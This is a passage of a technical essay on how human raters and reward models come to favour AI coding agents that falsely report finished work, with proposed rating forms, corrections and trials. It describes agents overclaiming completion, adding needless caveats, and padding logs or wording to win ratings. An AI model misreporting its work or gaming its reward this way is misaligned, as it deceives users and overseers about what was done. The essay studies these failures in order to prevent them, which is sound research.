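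For code reviews, the company could keep the sentence about the missing test in one copy of report B and delete it from another. Different raters compare each copy with the same rival report. If B wins 45% of comparisons with the sentence and 60% without it, disclosing the missing test lowers B's win rate by 15 percentage points and its Bradley-Terry score by 0.61. Detecting that gap takes about 170 ratings of each version, which the company can spread over many reports.

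### The "cannot judge" button

Suppose the log for report A doesn't load. An honest rater can't tell whether the agent read every file, but if the form has only two buttons, she has to pick a report anyway. A "cannot judge" button would let her say that she can't tell. It would also let raters avoid checking when they could check but don't want to.

Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether to offer a "don't know" option. Krosnick and colleagues (2002) analysed face-to-face and telephone interviews from around 1990 and concluded that the option invites satisficing. It reduced the number of usable answers without improving their quality, and many survey organisations now leave it out.

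Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) tested that advice online in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*. They asked 4,810 Americans eight policy questions and offered half of them a "don't know" option. That half declined to give an opinion 15% of the time, and 38.5% answered "don't know" about the estate tax. The other half could skip questions but did so only 10 times out of 19,240. One person who had chosen "don't know" and later faced the same question without that option wrote, "I had no idea at all what to answer on that one".

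People who knew little about politics used the option about twice as often as people who knew a lot. This doesn't settle the argument, because Krosnick's theory also predicts more satisficing when ability is low. The remaining answers are more informative, because people who had the option and still gave an opinion felt surer of it, especially on the estate tax. This suggests that some people who would otherwise have guessed chose the option instead.

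The effect on the overall results averaged one percentage point and wasn't statistically significant. Among the least informed people, though, support for keeping the estate tax fell from about half to 39%. Elkjær and Wlezien conclude that both sides are partly right, because the option mostly invites satisficing on familiar issues, while leaving it out can produce guesses on obscure ones.

Rating a code review is more like a knowledge test than an opinion poll, because there is a right answer. In *How Explicit "I Don't Know" Options Affect Survey Responses*, Ghassim reports experiments with more than 32,000 people in ten countries. On knowledge questions, a "don't know" option lowered the share of right answers among all responses but raised it among people who chose an answer. Ghassim concludes that the option causes some satisficing but becomes more valuable as questions get harder.

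AI researchers have set different rules for ties and abstentions. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges, gave its human raters separate "Tie" and "Can't tell" options. The physicians in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) were told to abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge confidently, and they abstained more on harder questions. Jain and colleagues offered "Can't confidently assess" but discouraged raters from using it and scored it as wrong. Wang and colleagues banned ties to keep raters from avoiding a choice, although raters could mark both responses as invalid or skip the task.

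Banning ties can produce disagreement instead of information. In the Nvidia dataset, raters' forced choices cancelled out on 22% of the samples, which the researchers discarded. Offering a tie as the only alternative is no better, because unsure people tend to choose the middle. When Pew Research Center added "Don't know" to a question about Chinese entertainment, the share of Australians who rated it as average fell from 40% to 27%. A tie should mean that the rater compared the reports and found them equal, so a rater who couldn't compare them needs a separate button.

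A company can test whether its own raters would abuse the "cannot judge" button by giving them pairs of reports with known answers, with the tidier report being right in half the pairs. It offers the button to a random half of the raters and withholds the logs for some pairs, so that "cannot judge" is the right response to those. Raters who use the button honestly will press it mostly when the logs are missing, while those who use it to save effort will press it about as often when they have the logs.

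The company can also use the pairs with logs to test the button. Suppose raters without the button get 700 of 1,000 pairs right, and raters with it press it on 200 of the same 1,000. If they get 600 of the other 800 right, the button has removed about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, as it would if those raters had been guessing. If they get only 560 right, it has removed about 140 right answers and 60 wrong ones, so the raters who pressed it could have done as well as everyone else. The company should keep the button if the result is close to 600 and change or remove it if it is close to 560.

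Until it has run the test, the company can offer the button but require a reason, such as "the log won't load" or "I don't know this programming language". Giving a reason takes some effort and tells the company what to fix. The skip function used in many surveys is a poor substitute for the button. *The effects of interactive requests* cites a Dutch study in which follow-up prompts worked best when people could skip questions but had no explicit "I don't know" option. However, almost nobody skipped in the survey by Elkjær and Wlezien, so such prompts would have reached hardly anyone.

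Pairs that raters can't judge should go to an expert. If the company drops them, it will train on the easy cases and its ratings will look more accurate than they are. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* recommends judging automated evaluators on both agreement and the share of cases they cover, and it makes sense to judge human raters the same way.

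### Help from an AI model

An AI model can find the relevant lines in a log much faster than a person. Some companies already let raters use such tools. The guidelines for human annotators in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), for example, cover using web search and language models. The risk is that raters will copy the model's opinion.

In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, raters did better with quoted evidence but relied too much on the AI's verdicts. On the sentences the AI was least confident about, showing raters evidence without a verdict raised their average accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. No other display made a significant difference overall.

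| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

Raters relied too much on the AI even though they saw warnings in several places on the screen that it could be wrong. Showing two opposing arguments avoided this problem but didn't help raters when the AI was right. For reports A and B, the assistant should therefore highlight the log entries that bear on each claim and leave the verdict to the rater.

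This advice works only for a limited time, because the evidence helped raters less as they gained practice. By the third round of the study, the fullest display, with verdicts and confidence, made raters less accurate than having no help. A company should keep withholding the assistant from a random group of raters so it can tell when the assistant stops helping.

AI can also save money by taking the easy cases. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62% and sent the remaining 15% of sentences to people who had the evidence display. Together, the AI and the people were right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. The savings could pay for a slower form on the hard cases. But this works only if the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy, as it did here. An AI judge that mistakes confident wording for success would fail to send people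 the reports they most need to see.

### Training raters and rewording the question

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) shows that training and wording can change how people choose. Reward-learning methods assume a formula for how people turn what they want into choices, and the researchers tried to bring people's choices closer to it. They showed people the quantities in the formula, trained them to follow it, or reworded the question. All three had significant effects, although rewording did so only for some combinations of formula and setting.

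These results support the general approach more than any particular wording. The tasks involved sequences of decisions, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* notes that the formulas differ much less when people compare single answers from a language model. People can also follow a formula without checking facts. Still, rewording the question takes little effort. The company could replace "Which is better?" with "Which agent did what the user asked and reported it accurately?" and measure the effect on planted pairs.

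Training raters costs more. At $60 an hour, ten practice pairs of ten minutes each would cost $100 per rater, or 20 cents per rating if she goes on to complete 500. After each mistake, the rater should see the log entry she missed. This makes her better at the task and shows her that somebody uses her answers, which should increase her motivation according to Krosnick's theory.

In the study by Jain and colleagues, unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the third. They attribute this to practice, but raters also spent longer on each sentence, averaging 2.4 minutes in the first round and 4.6 minutes in the third, when some had AI help. Part of the gain may therefore have come from the extra time, and a company that trains its raters but keeps the old time limit could lose that part.

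### Ratings after the outcome

*RLHS* proposes collecting ratings after the user has acted on the answer, because some faults become clear only then. In its main example, a simulated customer talks to a shopping chatbot, chooses a product, learns whether it meets the requirements and then rates the chatbot. A rating given straight after the conversation depends on the customer's expectations, which the chatbot can raise by exaggerating. But the chatbot's claims don't affect the simulation of whether the chosen product meets the requirements.

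The researchers trained one chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after the outcome, and 200 people then tried them. Right after the conversation, participants rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After they learned whether their purchase met the requirements, they rated the first chatbot 2.65 and the second 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first and 23% for the second.

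So people's immediate ratings couldn't be used to distinguish a misleading chatbot from an honest one. The study is weaker evidence about training on human ratings, because an AI model supplied the ratings used in training. The outcomes were also unusually clear, since a television either has the required resolution or doesn't, and participants found out at once.

In code reviews, a missed bug may take months to cause trouble, and often there is no bug to miss. Waiting for outcomes would therefore reward many lucky agents. A company can avoid both problems by planting bugs in the code before the agents review it. A bug planted in a randomly chosen file has a 22.5% chance of being in one of the nine skipped files. In the earlier example, where careful raters saw only the results, planting one bug would cut report A's share of the vote from 55% to 48%, and planting four in different files would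 cut it to 24%.

Planted bugs take work to prepare, and an agent might learn to look for the kinds of bugs the company plants. In that example, showing raters the record of actions works even better, cutting A's share to 5%.

### A complete form for reports A and B

The form in the table combines these choices and applies them to the original pair of reports. The times are estimates that would need correcting after a pilot.

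| Step | What the rater does | Result for A and B | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the request and lists what a finished job needs | All 40 files read and the tests run | 1 |
| 2 | Compares the list with each agent's record, with the reports hidden | A left nine files unread; B read every file but couldn't run one test | 1 |
| 3 | Judges two claims from each report, in plain wording, and links each to the record | A: "read every file" is contradicted, and "no problems in the code" is not settled. B: both "read every file" and "one test could not run" are supported | 3 |
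| 4 | Opens one randomly chosen file and checks whether either agent missed something obvious | No fault found | 3 |
| 5 | Makes a provisional choice, reads the full reports, and marks whether each admitted gap is real and useful to the user | Provisional choice is B; its missing test is real and useful to know about | 1 |
| 6 | Makes a final choice, marks a tie, or presses "cannot judge" and gives a reason | B | 1 |

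The third step allows 45 seconds per claim, while Jain and colleagues' raters needed at least two minutes to research a sentence. The shorter time is realistic only if the screen takes the rater straight to the relevant part of the log. Without the fourth step, raters would learn to count files and ignore the quality of the review.

The whole form takes ten minutes, so it costs $10 at the dollar a minute used in the earlier pay examples. A quick overall choice costs $1, so for the same money the company could buy ten quick choices on the same pair and go with the majority, breaking ties at random. Suppose 10% of quick raters check, 80% of raters using the form check, and the rest go by appearance. As before, raters who check are right 95% of the time, and the others pick the tidier report 70% of the time.

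| Pair | Majority of ten quick choices is right | One completed form is right |
|---|---|---|
| The tidier report is better | 93% | 90% |
| The tidier report is worse | 20% | 82% |
| A mix in which the tidier report is better 80% of the time | 78% | 88% |

The 80% is a guess, but on the mixed pairs the form beats ten quick choices as long as at least half of the raters who fill it in actually check. A company could measure that share with planted pairs before paying for the full version.

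Ten quick choices could also cover ten different pairs, which might train a reward model better than one careful rating. A compromise would be to use the full form on a tenth of the pairs and, on the rest, a three-minute version with just the comparison of records, one claim and the final choice. That would cost an average of $3.70 per pair. The full forms would show how often the short version gives the wrong answer.

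### Needless caveats, endless checking and long reports

Report B wins partly because it admits a gap. If the ratings always favour reports that do this, the agent may learn to add a warning to everything it writes. Sun and colleagues found a similar overcorrection when they trained models to resist misleading hints. When trained on misleading hints alone, Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, got slightly better at resisting them but much worse at using correct ones. After training balanced across all four kinds of question, misleading hints overturned 20.6% of the model's right answers, down from 31.5%, and the model still made good use of correct hints.

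The equivalent for code reviews is to include pairs in which both agents finished the job but one report adds "further issues may exist". The right answer for these pairs is the report without that sentence. The fifth step of the form also helps. "One test could not be run" counts in B's favour because it is true and lets the user know what to do next. "Further issues may exist" is true of nearly any code and should get no credit. If the log shows that every test ran, "one test could not be run" is as false as "Review complete" is in report A.

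An agent could also learn to impress raters with the record of its work, by reading every file five times or running tests that nobody needs. To guard against this, raters list what the job requires before they see what either agent did. Work beyond that list should count only if it turned up something useful. The panel can also display the time and money each agent spent, so that raters have a reason to prefer the faster of two equally good reviews. Raters who still can't tell after three minutes with the randomly chosen file should say so and move on.

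Long reports have less of an advantage when raters judge the same number of claims from each report, in the same plain wording. The software should always include the report's main conclusion and its explicit or implied claims about coverage, and draw other claims at random only if there is time for more. If it chose every claim at random, an agent could hide a false statement among trivial true ones. When two claims are drawn, a single false one has a 50% chance of being included if the report has four claims, but only a 5% chance if it has 40. The company can measure any remaining preference for longer reports by showing different raters a short and a padded report of the same work.

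## Training on the ratings and testing the result

Even with a good rating form, a reward model trained on the ratings can favour finished-looking answers more strongly than the raters did.

### What the reward model adds

Raters who slightly prefer plain statements will still sometimes choose a hedged one, but a reward model gives the same text the same score every time. If raters pick the plain version of an answer 55% of the time, the best-fitting reward model scores it 0.20 points above the hedged version in every comparison. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that even a shift from 50% to 53% adds 0.12 points to the gap. With the penalty weight β at 0.1, those 0.12 points multiply the odds of the favoured output by 3.3 at the theoretical end point of training.

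Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured how heavily five public reward models penalise doubt. They took questions with known answers and wrote each answer in two ways, "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". They argue that a reward model that is capable of the task should rank the four versions like this:

$$r(\text{correct, plain}) \ge r(\text{correct, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, plain})$$

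The reward models often didn't follow this order. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was plain, they picked the correct answer 22.6 percentage points less often, on average, than when both were plain. The drop was 9.4 points for an older model and between 22.6 and 30.6 points for the four newer ones. When both answers were wrong, the reward models nearly always preferred the plain one, except for one model on one set of questions.

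The penalty on hedged answers may have a sensible origin, since they are wrong more often than plain ones. But in these tests it often outweighed the difference between a right answer and a wrong one. Fein and colleagues tested finished reward models, so they can't say whether the penalty came from careless raters, careful raters or something else in training.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared how reward models and people respond to five features of answers: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each, adding more of that feature while leaving the rest alone. Three people then compared each rewrite with the original. On average, the features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a clear positive one with a reward model's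 (+0.36).

Some of these preferences were only weak in the reward models' training data. When one answer used jargon and the other didn't, people had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models disagreed with the human majority about jargon more than half the time.

Some of this gap may come from the raters, though. For four of the five features, participants could judge at most three pairs per study and had to justify each choice in writing, so they were probably more careful than the people who produced the training data. The experiment can't show whether the reward model exaggerated the preferences in the ratings it was trained on or accurately learned the preferences of hastier raters.

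### Correcting the reward model

Leng, Huang and colleagues developed an earlier correction for stated confidence in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024). They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 2" to identical answers and found that reward models consistently gave a higher score to the version with the higher number, whether the answer was good or bad.

Their first remedy gives the reward model further training on four versions of each preference pair, with high and low confidence attached to both the chosen and the rejected answer. It minimises

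$$-\log \sigma\bigl(r_{\text{chosen, high}} - r_{\text{chosen, low}}\bigr) - \log \sigma\bigl(r_{\text{rejected, low}} - r_{\text{rejected, high}}\bigr)$$

so high confidence earns a better score on chosen answers and a worse one on rejected answers. The second remedy leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores while the main model is training:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5)$$

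Here *r̂* is the score without the confidence line, *r̄* is a running average of recent scores, and *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If the model claims 90% confidence, an answer one point above average gains 0.8 points, and an answer one point below average loses 0.8 points.

On a set of common-sense questions, the second remedy cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 17.3 to 4.6 percentage points, with accuracy almost unchanged. It helped much less on maths problems that the model had to answer without showing its reasoning. The model got about 11% of these right, and the gap fell only from 88 to 80 points.

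Neither remedy uses trusted answers, so both take little work to apply, but they also reproduce the raters' mistakes. If hurried raters chose report A, the first remedy trains the reward model to treat a high confidence score as correct for report A.

Fein and colleagues' correction needs no retraining. Just before a reward model produces its score, it represents the request and the answer as a long list of numbers, **h**. The researchers averaged these lists for hedged answers and for plain ones, took the difference as the direction **p** that represents hedging, and removed it from every new list:

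$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p} \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

The average penalty for a hedge shrank from 22.6 points to almost nothing. The table gives results for one of the highest-ranked public reward models, Skywork-Llama-8B, on exam questions in 57 subjects.

| Comparison | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct but hedged against wrong but plain: picks the correct one | 46.3% | 73.0% |
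| Wrong and hedged against wrong and plain: picks the hedged one | 2.4% | 47.1% |
| Correct and plain against correct and hedged, on questions it can answer: picks the plain one | 99.7% | 65.4% |
| The same, on questions it gets wrong: picks the plain one | 98.6% | 33.7% |

The last two rows are encouraging because the corrected model scores plain statements higher when it can identify the right answer and hedged ones higher when it can't. Accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, stayed within the researchers' five-point margin. That margin is generous, since it roughly equals the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

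A similar correction for stated confidence had mixed results. It raised the correlation measuring how well one reward model matched confidence to correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. At full strength, it lowered Skywork-Llama-8B's from 0.35 to 0.13, apparently because it removed useful information along with the bias. Fein and colleagues did not train any language models with the corrected scores, and they worked mainly with questions that have a checkable answer.

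For code reviews, the company would have to build the direction from reports with and without an admitted gap, because "one test could not be run" isn't a hedge. Removing that direction should reduce the sentence's effect on the reward model's score, but it wouldn't make the model better at distinguishing true admissions from false ones.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used contrasting examples to correct reward models' bias toward features such as vagueness, jargon and length. They started with pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the chosen one. On average, the share of pairs on which the model disagreed with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length.

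Disagreement rose for the other two features, from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had already favored lists about as much as people did and flattery somewhat less, so training them to penalize both overcorrected. The same would happen if a company's contrasting examples always penalized "Review complete", because the agent would learn to avoid the phrase even after reading all 40 files. As with planted pairs, the company should vary the log and keep the report the same, so that the phrase is rewarded only when the log supports it. This requires giving the reward model the log as well as the report.

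### Beginnings and endings

A finding by Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) seems to count against the idea that raters reward confident endings. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, they cut off the later part of every answer in several preference datasets and trained reward models on what was left. They then tested the models on RewardBench, where the task is to give the better of two answers the higher score.

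| Preference dataset | Accuracy with full answers | With the first 40% | With the first 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 76.4% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 71.9% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 69.7% | 55.6% |
| SHP, with answers written by people | 70.1% | 69.9% | 67.1% |

Removing the last 60% of each answer made little difference, and in two of the datasets it helped. If raters had mostly reacted to closing lines, the removal should have ruined the data. A related experiment in *Shallow Preference Signals* compared a model trained on preferences with its starting version and found that the two differed most in the first words of their answers.

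Still, these results show only that the beginning of an answer is enough to predict which answer people prefer. A clear answer tends to be clear throughout, so the last 40% might have predicted the choice just as well. Qi and colleagues kept only beginnings, so measuring how much endings add would require testing endings alone too. A reward model can also predict the choice from the first 40% of an answer even if raters read all of it.

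The finding therefore weakens the claim that endings specifically sway raters. Finished-looking answers may still sway them, because an answer can look finished from its first line. Report A is so short that "Review complete" is both its opening and most of its text. If openings matter most, hiding only the closing summary will leave much of the problem in place. That is one reason to hide both reports at first, as the complete rating form does.

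The result is unlikely to hold for a reward model that receives an agent's entire run. Suppose both agents read the same 31 files in the same order. Their logs are identical until agent A stops, so the first 40% contains nothing to distinguish careful work from unfinished work. The evidence is in the last nine files, the failed test and the report. Qi and colleagues studied single replies, and warn that training on shortened answers may raise benchmark scores while moving models further from what people value.

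A company can use its own reports to test whether a sentence's position affects ratings. It puts "One test could not be run" at the start of one copy of report B and at the end of another, and gives the copies to different raters. It then compares the raters' choices with the reward model's scores. If raters penalise the sentence equally in both places but the reward model scores the report lower only when the sentence is at the start, the reward model has added a bias that the raters don't have.

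### Dropping, down-weighting and modelling

A company that already has careless ratings can drop them, give them less weight, or use a statistical model to estimate what careful raters would have said.

AI companies have long disagreed about whether to discard some ratings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts an early OpenAI project with one at Anthropic, where researchers did not filter raters by agreement and banned only a few whose work was very poor. The researchers hoped a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one. This approach reduces the effect of random errors, but not of a preference for tidy reports that raters share.

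Dropping inconsistent raters could also remove most of the workforce. In the PRISM data that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, the median rater gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar items they rated. Background, ideology and personality explained almost none of the differences between raters, at least in the PluriHarms data, so a company couldn't avoid inconsistent people by hiring differently.

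Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) compared several options in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. Their statistical model first guesses the right answer to each pair and estimates how often each rater matches it. It then uses those estimates to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing much. A separate step gives pairs more weight in training when reliable raters agree on them. The table gives the results for a Llama model trained on 10,461 pairs from 227 raters.

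| Treatment of the ratings | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Win rate on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Drop the pairs that raters felt least sure about | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Weight pairs by agreement, without estimating reliability | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Estimate reliability, without weighting pairs | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Do both | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Estimating reliability accounted for most of the gain. The method also treated 29% of the pairs as ties, compared with 12% when all votes counted equally, and left them out of training. Results were less consistent for a Qwen model, whose Arena-Hard score fell from 78.2% to 77.1% under the same training method. Both benchmarks rely on AI judges, which may themselves favour answers that look finished.

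The method infers reliability from agreement, which is its main weakness when raters make little effort. Suppose that 90% of raters pick the tidier report nine times in ten, whether or not it is better, while the other 10% check and are right 95% of the time. If the tidier report is better in 80% of pairs and each pair has many ratings, the method will treat the tidier report as the right answer in every pair. It will then estimate that the careless raters are 90% reliable and the careful ones 77% reliable.

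An experiment in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) also suggests that shared errors are harder to correct than random ones. The researchers trained a program to predict human ratings from several AI judges' scores, then corrupted the human ratings. The program handled random noise fairly well but performed poorly when the ratings were systematically shifted or compressed.

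Planted pairs let the company measure checking without relying on agreement. Suppose it uses them to identify which raters check, then returns to the pair in which report A is tidier but false. Of its 1,000 raters, 10% check, and the other figures are the same as before.

| Treatment of raters who don't check | B's share |
|---|---|
| Count them fully | 36.5% |
| Give them half weight | 41.8% |
| Give them a quarter of the weight | 50% |
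| Give them a tenth of the weight | 64.2% |
| Drop them | 95% |

Giving careless raters half weight still leaves the false report ahead, because there are nine of them for every careful rater. Dropping the careless raters leaves only 100 ratings, but that is enough to put B's share between about 91% and 99%.

If the company knows only the proportion of raters who check, and can't tell which ones they are, it has to rearrange the earlier formula:

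$$a = \frac{P(B) - (1-v)(1-b)}{v} = \frac{0.365 - 0.9 \times 0.3}{0.1} = 0.95$$

In principle, this recovers the careful raters' verdict, but dividing by *v* makes every error ten times larger. If the company believes that *b*, the pull of appearance, is 65% when it is really 70%, it will estimate that careful raters are split evenly. Even with 1,000 ratings, chance could move the estimate by about 30 points in either direction. A simple filter based on planted pairs therefore works better than the formula here, and the formula is useful only when a large share of raters check.

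Dropping raters who don't check can also narrow the training data. If the few who remain are all experts in one programming language, the reward model will learn little about the others. Down-weighting is a reasonable compromise when a rater's results on planted pairs don't show clearly whether they check. It also suits raters who click at random, since they only add noise.

### Information that nobody gathered

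Suppose that no rater opens the log. In one case, agent A read 31 files, and in another it read all 40, but its report is the same both times. Raters who see only the report must treat the two cases alike:

$$P(\text{pick A} \mid \text{31 files}) = P(\text{pick A} \mid \text{40 files})$$

A vote for A is then equally likely in both cases, so no number of such votes provides evidence about which one occurred. A statistical model can reweight the votes, and a correction can remove the reward model's bias against hedges, but neither can recover the number of files.

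This changes if even a few raters check, although each vote is still weak evidence. If 10% check, A gets 63.5% of the votes when the agent skipped files and missed a bug, and 72.5% when the agent did the work, assuming 95% of the raters who check prefer A in that case. Telling the two cases apart reliably takes hundreds of votes, while anyone who looks at the log can do it immediately.

Giving the reward model the log isn't enough if the labels never depended on the log, because training won't teach the reward model to use it. The company has to get the missing information from another source, such as a program that counts opened files, an expert's review or a set of planted bugs. Careful raters can also supply it, but an automated check is often cheaper.

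### A trial of rater effort

To find out whether low effort causes premature closure, a company would have to train some agents on quick ratings and others on careful ratings of the same work, then compare how they behave. The trial needs a set of, say, 5,000 pairs of runs by the same starting agent, with the reports and logs for each run. The company assigns raters at random to two groups, and each group rates every pair once.

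Both groups of raters see the same screen, answer the same question and earn the same hourly wage. Quick raters choose from a first impression within a minute. Checking raters get up to ten minutes and must mark the part of the log that supports their choice. At $60 an hour, the quick ratings cost $5,000 and the checked ratings cost up to $50,000.

This comparison varies effort and time together. A third group could have ten minutes per pair but be paid by the pair, with no requirement to open the log. These raters would have time to check the log but would lose money by doing so, so skipping it would be low effort in the strict sense. If their ratings resemble the quick group's, lack of effort is enough to produce the bias.

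The company then trains one reward model on each group's ratings, using the same starting model, settings and input for both. The input has to include the logs, because without them a reward model might learn only what careful reports tend to look like, even from careful ratings. If the two reward models give nearly identical scores to new reports, the company can stop there. If the scores differ, it uses each reward model to train a copy of the starting agent on the same requests.

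Finally, the company gives both agents tasks that neither has seen, including some long and tedious ones, and compares each report with its log. OverclaimBench could supply such tasks. The main result is the share of all runs that contain an overclaim, because a rate based only on unfinished jobs could mislead if one agent finished more jobs than the other. The share of runs that stop early and the share that leave a gap unmentioned are separate results. Whoever compares the reports with the logs shouldn't know which agent wrote each report.

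Measuring how badly raters misjudge the agents isn't enough. Lang and colleagues give an example in which training produces the best possible agent even though the rater overestimates it.

Three other differences between the groups could produce a misleading result:

| Possible confusion | Control |
|---|---|
| Length: quick raters may simply prefer shorter or longer reports | In a random half of the pairs, edit both reports to the same length, and train an extra reward model for each group on that half alone |
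| Tone: quick raters may respond to confident wording, whatever the report claims | In a separate random half, rewrite both reports in the same plain style, and again train an extra reward model for each group |
| Skill: one group may happen to contain better programmers | Test everyone first, match raters with similar scores, and assign one of each match to each group at random |

Both groups rate the same reports, so differences in length and tone can't explain the result unless one group reacts to them more strongly. The extra reward models show whether this happened. If quick ratings still favour false claims of completion after the editing, length and tone aren't the whole explanation. The company should also compare the test scores of raters who quit in each group, because careful rating is more tiring and may cause different people to quit.

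### How many ratings and training runs

The first thing to establish is that the two groups really choose differently. The company can add planted pairs in which the tidier report is false, keep them out of training, and compare how often each group picks report B. In the earlier workforce, B won 36.5% of comparisons when 10% of raters checked and 50% when 31% did. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs

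$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[\,0.365 \times 0.635 + 0.5 \times 0.5\,\bigr]}{(0.5 - 0.365)^2} \approx 207$$

comparisons, or about 210. This assumes that every comparison is independent, which isn't true if the same person makes several of them. When each rater gives *m* ratings and the correlation between one person's ratings is ρ, the requirement grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 20 ratings per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9 and each group needs about 610 ratings from 31 raters. If the correlation is 0.2, each group needs about 1,000 ratings. Asking more people for fewer ratings each lowers the total. With three planted pairs per rater and a correlation of 0.1, each group needs only about 250 ratings from 84 raters. The company should also spread the ratings over dozens of different pairs, or the result could depend on one unusual report.

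These numbers are enough to show a difference between the raters, but not between the agents. Two training runs on identical data can produce agents that behave differently, because training involves random choices such as the order of the examples. If the company trains only one agent per group, it can't tell whether a difference between the two agents comes from the ratings or from these random choices, even if it tests each agent on 10,000 tasks.

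Suppose overclaim rates vary between runs on the same data with a standard deviation of five percentage points. Two single runs would then differ by at least ten points about 16% of the time by chance alone. Detecting a true difference of ten points with 80% probability takes about five runs per group. Some runs should train on ratings from different halves of the raters, since repeated training on the same ratings can't show whether a few unusual raters caused the result.

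Five runs per group would be expensive. Ten runs as long as those of Chandna and colleagues would occupy a machine with eight graphics cards for a month, and a modern coding agent would need far more computing power. A company could start with a small open model, but it may lack the ability to finish long reviews.

### What would count against the hypothesis

If the hypothesis is right, quick raters should pick false but finished-looking reports more often than raters who check, the reward model trained on their ratings should score such reports higher, and the agents trained with that model should overclaim more. A failure of any of these predictions would count against the hypothesis, provided that the checking group did check more than the quick group.

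| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Quick raters pick the tidier report more often when it is false, and their agents overclaim more | Low effort can cause overclaiming |
| Quick raters pick it more often, but the agents overclaim equally | The bias exists in the ratings but doesn't change behaviour enough to matter in this setting |
| Quick raters choose almost at random on every kind of pair | Low effort adds noise, with no bias towards finished-looking reports |
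| Both groups' agents overclaim more than the starting agent, by the same amount | The cause is something the groups share, such as short training tasks |
| Agents trained on quick ratings overclaim less | The hypothesis is wrong for these tasks |
| Both groups check equally often | The trial failed and provides no evidence either way |

The company has to decide in advance how close the groups' results must be to count as equal. With five runs per group and the same variation between runs, an observed difference of zero would still be compatible with a true difference of up to about seven points in either direction. Ruling out a difference larger than three points would take more than 20 runs per group. A small trial that finds no difference could therefore rule out low effort as a major cause of overclaiming under the conditions it tested, but not as a minor one.
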